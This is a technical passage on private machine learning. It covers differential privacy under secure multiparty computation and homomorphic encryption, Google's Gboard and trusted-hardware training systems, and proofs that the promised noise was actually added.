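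In practice, participants add more than their share of the noise. If half of them secretly cooperate with the server, they can subtract their own noise from the total, leaving only about 71% of the intended standard deviation. To guard against this, each of the 1,000 participants can add 1/500 of the variance instead of 1/1,000. If everyone is honest, the total is then about 41% noisier than necessary, which is still far less than 32 times as much noise.

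MPC can go further by carrying out the whole training process and generating the noise, so that no participant knows any part of it. Pentyala and colleagues did this for logistic regression and won a 2021 competition on secure genome analysis. Their method adds noise once, to the finished weights. This is possible because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. If every record has length at most 1, changing one of n records moves that solution by at most

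$$\frac{2}{n\Lambda},$$

where Λ is the strength of the penalty. The noise can therefore shrink as the dataset grows. If ten hospitals with 1,000 records each pool their data under MPC, they need a tenth of the noise that one hospital would need alone. If each hospital instead adds noise to its own model before they average the ten, the noise falls only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. MPC also works when the organisations hold different facts about the same people, such as laboratory results and medical bills, in which case they could not train separate models and average them.

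For neural networks, the usual approach is to run DP-SGD itself under MPC. *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 in seven minutes on a local network. CryptGPU, an earlier MPC system, needed more than 16 hours to reach the same accuracy without differential privacy. Most of the time saved comes from pre-training. Each participant runs its own images through a public model without encryption, so only a small classifier has to be trained under MPC. The combination can therefore be practical, but it depends on having a suitable public model.

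Encryption can make clipping inexact. To shorten a gradient to the clipping norm, the servers have to divide by its length, and fast encrypted methods only approximate this division. A small error could let a gradient slightly longer than the limit through unclipped, which would invalidate the privacy proof. A developer therefore cannot assume that a standard encrypted version of DP-SGD has the same ε as the ordinary one. Ruan and colleagues designed a new clipping protocol to avoid this problem.

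Yıldırım and colleagues propose using less noise during training, or none. Participants train under homomorphic encryption without adding noise, and a server adds it only to copies of the model that the participants decrypt to check progress or release the final version. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, this gave a test loss (lower is better) of 1.09, compared with 2.37 when participants added noise in every round. The estimated ε was also lower, at 4.32 instead of 7.26.

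These estimates come from attacks, so they are much weaker evidence than a proven ε of 4.32 would be. A proof would need a limit on how far one participant can move the final weights. Such a limit is simple for logistic regression, but a tight one is hard to find for a neural network trained over many rounds. The design also assumes that the server does not collude with any participant, because the server knows the noise it added and could subtract it from the decrypted model. The better test loss is encouraging, but an organisation that needs a formal guarantee cannot yet replace DP-SGD with this method.

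### Google's keyboard and other deployed systems

Google's Gboard is the best-documented deployment of the combined approach. Its language models have had formal differential privacy guarantees since 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google combined federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy in the product. Even with these tools and millions of users, Google chose a budget of ε = 8.9 for the Spanish model.

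Google has since replaced that design for some models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on trusted hardware. Phones used to calculate and send gradients. They now encrypt the training data and upload it with a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, also running on trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The program adds noise during training and releases only the differentially private results.

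Google publishes the permitted programs in a public log, and each phone checks the log before uploading. Outsiders can read the code to confirm that it adds the noise, whereas under the old system phone owners could not check what the server did. The hardware also prevents the operator from repeatedly restarting the program from an earlier point to collect several noisy versions of the same result and average out the noise.

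Daly and colleagues report budgets as zero-concentrated differential privacy, which uses a parameter ρ. The formula

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

gives a valid ε for any chosen δ. The table applies it with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The last column gives the limit on an attacker's accuracy in a balanced guess about one phone, using the Gaussian formula with μ = √(2ρ).

| English model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Attacker's accuracy |
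|---|---|---|---|
| Previous production model | 0.641 | 8.3 | at most 71% |
| New system | 0.215 | 4.7 | at most 63% |

Google describes this as a threefold reduction in the privacy budget. That is correct for ρ, but ε fell by less than half, which is still a substantial improvement. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new model had no clear effect on typing speed or on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

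Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. Under the old system, a phone could take part only while it was charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so the server had little control over when it contributed. In one comparison over 5,000 training rounds, a phone could have contributed up to eight times, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new system has all the uploads before training starts, so the server could limit each phone to three contributions at least 1,822 rounds apart. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

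The new system can also learn from more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used contributions from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. In this case, better protection of the inputs let Google use less noise for the same guarantee, but it still needed the noise because it puts the finished model on people's phones.

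The main drawback is that the training data now leave the phone, whereas the old system sent only gradients. The data are encrypted, but someone who broke the security of the AMD or Intel chips could read what people had typed. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known weaknesses. They have also trained only models with up to 10 million parameters, far fewer than VaultGemma's one billion, and larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected system.

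Google uses a similar design to study how people use its AI features. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model on trusted hardware sorts transcripts into topics. Analysts see only noisy counts of those topics. Google's slides for a 2026 USENIX talk give a budget of ε = 1 per user for discovering which topics appear. This much smaller budget is practical because counting topics requires far less information from the data than training a model does.

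### Proving that the noise was added

When a company announces ε = 8, the public normally has to trust that it added the noise. A privacy audit of the finished model can disprove the claim but cannot confirm it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, every differentially private training method has a sabotaged version that looks the same to anyone who queries the model without knowing a secret trigger. Someone who knows the trigger can make the sabotaged model reveal the training data.

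Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes Confidential-DPproof, a system that lets a model's owner prove to an auditor that it ran DP-SGD with the promised guarantee. The auditor sees neither the training data nor the model. The proof must cover the source of the noise as well as the arithmetic, because an owner who could choose the noise freely might pick values close to zero.

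These proofs take a lot of computation because the owner has to express every step of training as a huge set of equations. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) also notes that Confidential-DPproof requires the two sides to exchange a great deal of data. The 2025 paper on public verification offers a less demanding method, in which checking the proof takes less work than training the model. For n training examples and d weights, the verifier needs n gradients and d⌈log₂ n⌉ random numbers, which is 20 random numbers per weight for a million examples. The method applies to convex problems, such as logistic regression, but not to deep networks.

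Trusted hardware is again the faster alternative. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a secure processor monitors DP-SGD while ordinary graphics processors do most of the computation, then produces evidence that they followed the procedure. This makes private training only modestly slower, but the public has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Neither kind of proof makes a large privacy budget safer or extends a guarantee for one X-ray to all of a patient's images.
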